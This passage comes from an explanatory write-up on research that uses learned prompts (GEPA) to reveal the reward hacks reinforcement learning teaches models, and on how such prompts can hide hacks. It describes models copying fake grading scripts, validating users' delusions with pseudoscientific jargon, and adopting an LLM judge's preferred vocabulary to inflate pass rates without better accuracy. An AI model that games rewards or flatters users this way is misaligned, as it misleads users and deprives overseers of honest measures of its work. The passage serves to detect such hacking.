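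Biddulph and Carroll point out that one search produces only one prompt, so a person could do this editing by hand. Monitoring a model's reasoning, by contrast, requires reading it for every response.

### Leftover phrases that still cause hacking

In a few cases, the language model that sanitized the prompts deleted the main description of a hack but left phrases that still led to some hacking. The hacking rate was lower than with the full prompt but did not fall to its minimum. Biddulph and Carroll give three examples.

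| What remained in the prompt | Its effect on the target model | What a reader might take it for |
|---|---|---|
| Sample answers that show the hack | The model imitates them | Ordinary demonstrations |
| "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" | When the hint is a fake script that seems to grade the answer, the model copies the script's answer more often | A harmless role |
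| An instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum", "Surveillance" and "RFID" | The model tends to support the user's beliefs with pseudoscience | Advice on tone |

The jargon example shows that a sentence's effect can depend on the rest of the prompt. The full flattery prompt contains the same jargon in its line about tone. The explicit rule made that line redundant, so it didn't contribute to reward and the shortening method removed it. Without the rule, such a line could still lead the model to validate a delusion.

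The order of the two interventions might therefore matter. Shortening first would delete the jargon before it could have an effect on its own, while sanitizing first would leave it in place. Measuring the hacking rate for both orders would be an easy test. Shortening first probably wouldn't remove every leftover, because it would keep any phrase that adds to the reward.

Biddulph and Carroll reply that this may not be a big problem, since a person could read the prompt, notice the odd parts and consider whether they might be hacks. That would probably work for the jargon. The sentence about a grading script is harder to catch, because it looks suspicious only to someone who knows that some of the questions contain fake scripts. The reverse use of GEPA described earlier is another reason for caution, since nobody would have expected facts about honey and the Nile to ruin a model's mathematics.

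A controlled test of the sanitized prompt would be more reliable than a second reading. For the flattery setting, a tester could present the same false idea twice, once with the memories of a trusting user and once with those of a skeptic. If the model supports the idea more often for the trusting user, part of the hack remains. The tester should also measure how often the model supports the idea overall, because leftover jargon could lead it to encourage both users equally, giving both bad answers without any difference between them. For the exam questions, the same test would compare the model's answers to each question with and without its hint.

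Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce unreadable strings like those from GCG, and don't expect it to unless someone trains the optimizer model to write them.

### Hacks that the prompt does not reveal

A learned prompt describes a change from what the model already did. If the target model hacks without being told to, the search has little reason to add an instruction. Suppose that a hack adds $v$ to the reward of a response, and that the model commits it in a share $h_0$ of responses without an instruction and $h_1$ with one. The instruction then raises the average reward by

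$$v\,(h_1-h_0).$$

If the instruction raises the share of responses that hack from 0.10 to 0.95, it gains $0.85v$, and the search is likely to find and keep it. If the share is already 0.90, raising it to 0.95 gains only $0.05v$, which could easily be too small to detect with a small selection set. The final prompt may then leave out the model's most common hack.

In an early version of the word-chain setting, the user's message asked the model to assess each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism at all, even before any optimization. It was already doing what the flawed reward favored. Biddulph and Carroll solved the problem by having the message ask for "as many reasons as possible" that each phrase might be invalid, which gave the learned prompt a behavior to change.

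They conclude that anyone using this method to check a real training environment may have to start with a model that doesn't already hack. But they could fix the word-chain setting because they knew which hack to look for. In an unfamiliar environment, a developer would first have to examine the model's responses under the seed prompt, and might overlook a hack there for the same reasons as before.

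A hack can also appear in a prompt's text without looking like one. In a production case that Wahi describes, a language model judged the explanations that another system gave for the defects it found. An edit to the system's prompt led it to adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate for its explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Only a separate measurement showed that its precision in identifying defects had not changed. A person reading the prompt might approve an instruction to use certain terms as ordinary style guidance.

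Wahi also mentions an incident in which corrupted labels caused a prompt to lose correct compliance rules. Because the rules are missing, reading the final text would not reveal the problem, but comparing it with an earlier version would. Prompts have an advantage over weights here, since developers can keep every version, see which words changed and restore the old text.

### Less reward than reinforcement learning

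In two of the three settings, no learned prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. GEPA had outperformed reinforcement learning on average across Agrawal and colleagues' six tasks, so its relative performance seems to depend on the task. Biddulph and Carroll note that some strategies may be hard to express in words, and that a prompt search makes a few large changes while reinforcement learning makes many small ones.

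How much this matters depends on the purpose. A developer who plans to deploy the prompted model loses some performance, but the model's weights contain nothing new. For someone who wants to find out what reinforcement learning would teach a model, the missing reward is a more serious problem, because it could come from a hack that the prompt never mentions. The missing reward could also be harmless, since the trained model might follow the same strategy more consistently, as a program executed GPT-4's grammar rules more reliably than GPT-4 did.

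Showing GEPA the teacher model's responses closed part of the gap. This helped even when GEPA did not see the teacher's reasoning, so it could also work with a teacher whose reasoning is absent or unintelligible. The resulting prompt partly describes what the teacher has learned.

Biddulph and Carroll think there is plenty of room for improvement. Among other things, they suggest training the teacher to explain what it has learned, and using reinforcement learning to make the optimizer model better at writing prompts. The second idea could make prompts harder to read. If the model is rewarded only for how well its prompts score, the training does not reward clarity, and the model might learn to write phrases that work for no visible reason. But Sayana and colleagues trained a prompt writer this way, and its best prompt for the logic puzzles was still a clear procedure in English.

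A commenter on the work proposed a way to study what the prompt fails to capture. Researchers would run the trained model and the prompted model on the same inputs and take the difference between their average internal activity. They could then analyze this difference, for example with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into components that people can often label. If the analysis pointed to a missing strategy, they could add it to the prompt and continue the search. The results would be harder to read than a prompt, and nobody has yet shown that this method would identify a missing hack.

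The same reader suggested running the search several times with different random seeds and checking whether the prompts agree. An instruction that recurs in every prompt is more likely to reflect the reward than one that appears once. Repetition would also catch hacks that a single search happens to miss. If each search independently describes a hack with probability $q$, the chance that none of $k$ searches does so is

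$$(1-q)^k.$$

With $q=0.7$, a figure chosen only for illustration, a single search would miss the hack 30% of the time, and three searches would all miss it less than 3% of the time. The calculation doesn't apply to a hack that the target model already commits, because that would make every search less likely to include it. Three prompts could then agree with one another and all omit the hack.
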